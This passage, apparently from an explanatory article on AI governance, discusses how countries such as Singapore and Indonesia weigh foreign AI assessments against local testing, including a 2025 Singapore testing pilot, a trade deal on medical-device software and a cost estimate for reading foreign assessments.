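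Singapore combines public and private testing. Its institute helped lead the Network's joint exercises, while a government pilot in 2025 paired 17 organisations that use AI with 16 specialist testers from nine places. Dias reports that the pilot showed how much the right test depends on the use, since an error rate acceptable in a customer-service chatbot is unacceptable in a hospital. In one pairing, an assessor based in Canada and Sweden worked with a Taiwanese company whose recruitment software has customers across Southeast Asia. Singapore relies on foreign testers for some products but helps decide what they test.

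Indonesia's mixture fits less well. It judged Grok for itself, but in a trade deal it agreed to accept American authorisations for medical devices, including AI software. How well that software works on Indonesian patients is a local question, so s_foreign may be low and a small local test could be worth the cost. Refusing might have meant higher tariffs, which the formulas don't include.

Many governments have not yet reached this choice. A 2024 United Nations survey cited by Dias found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, had joined none of seven leading AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Such a country could still start by assigning one or two officials to read foreign assessments, the cheapest useful step in the calculation. At $1 million a year, this is better than doing nothing for any capability fault that would cost the country more than about $16 million.
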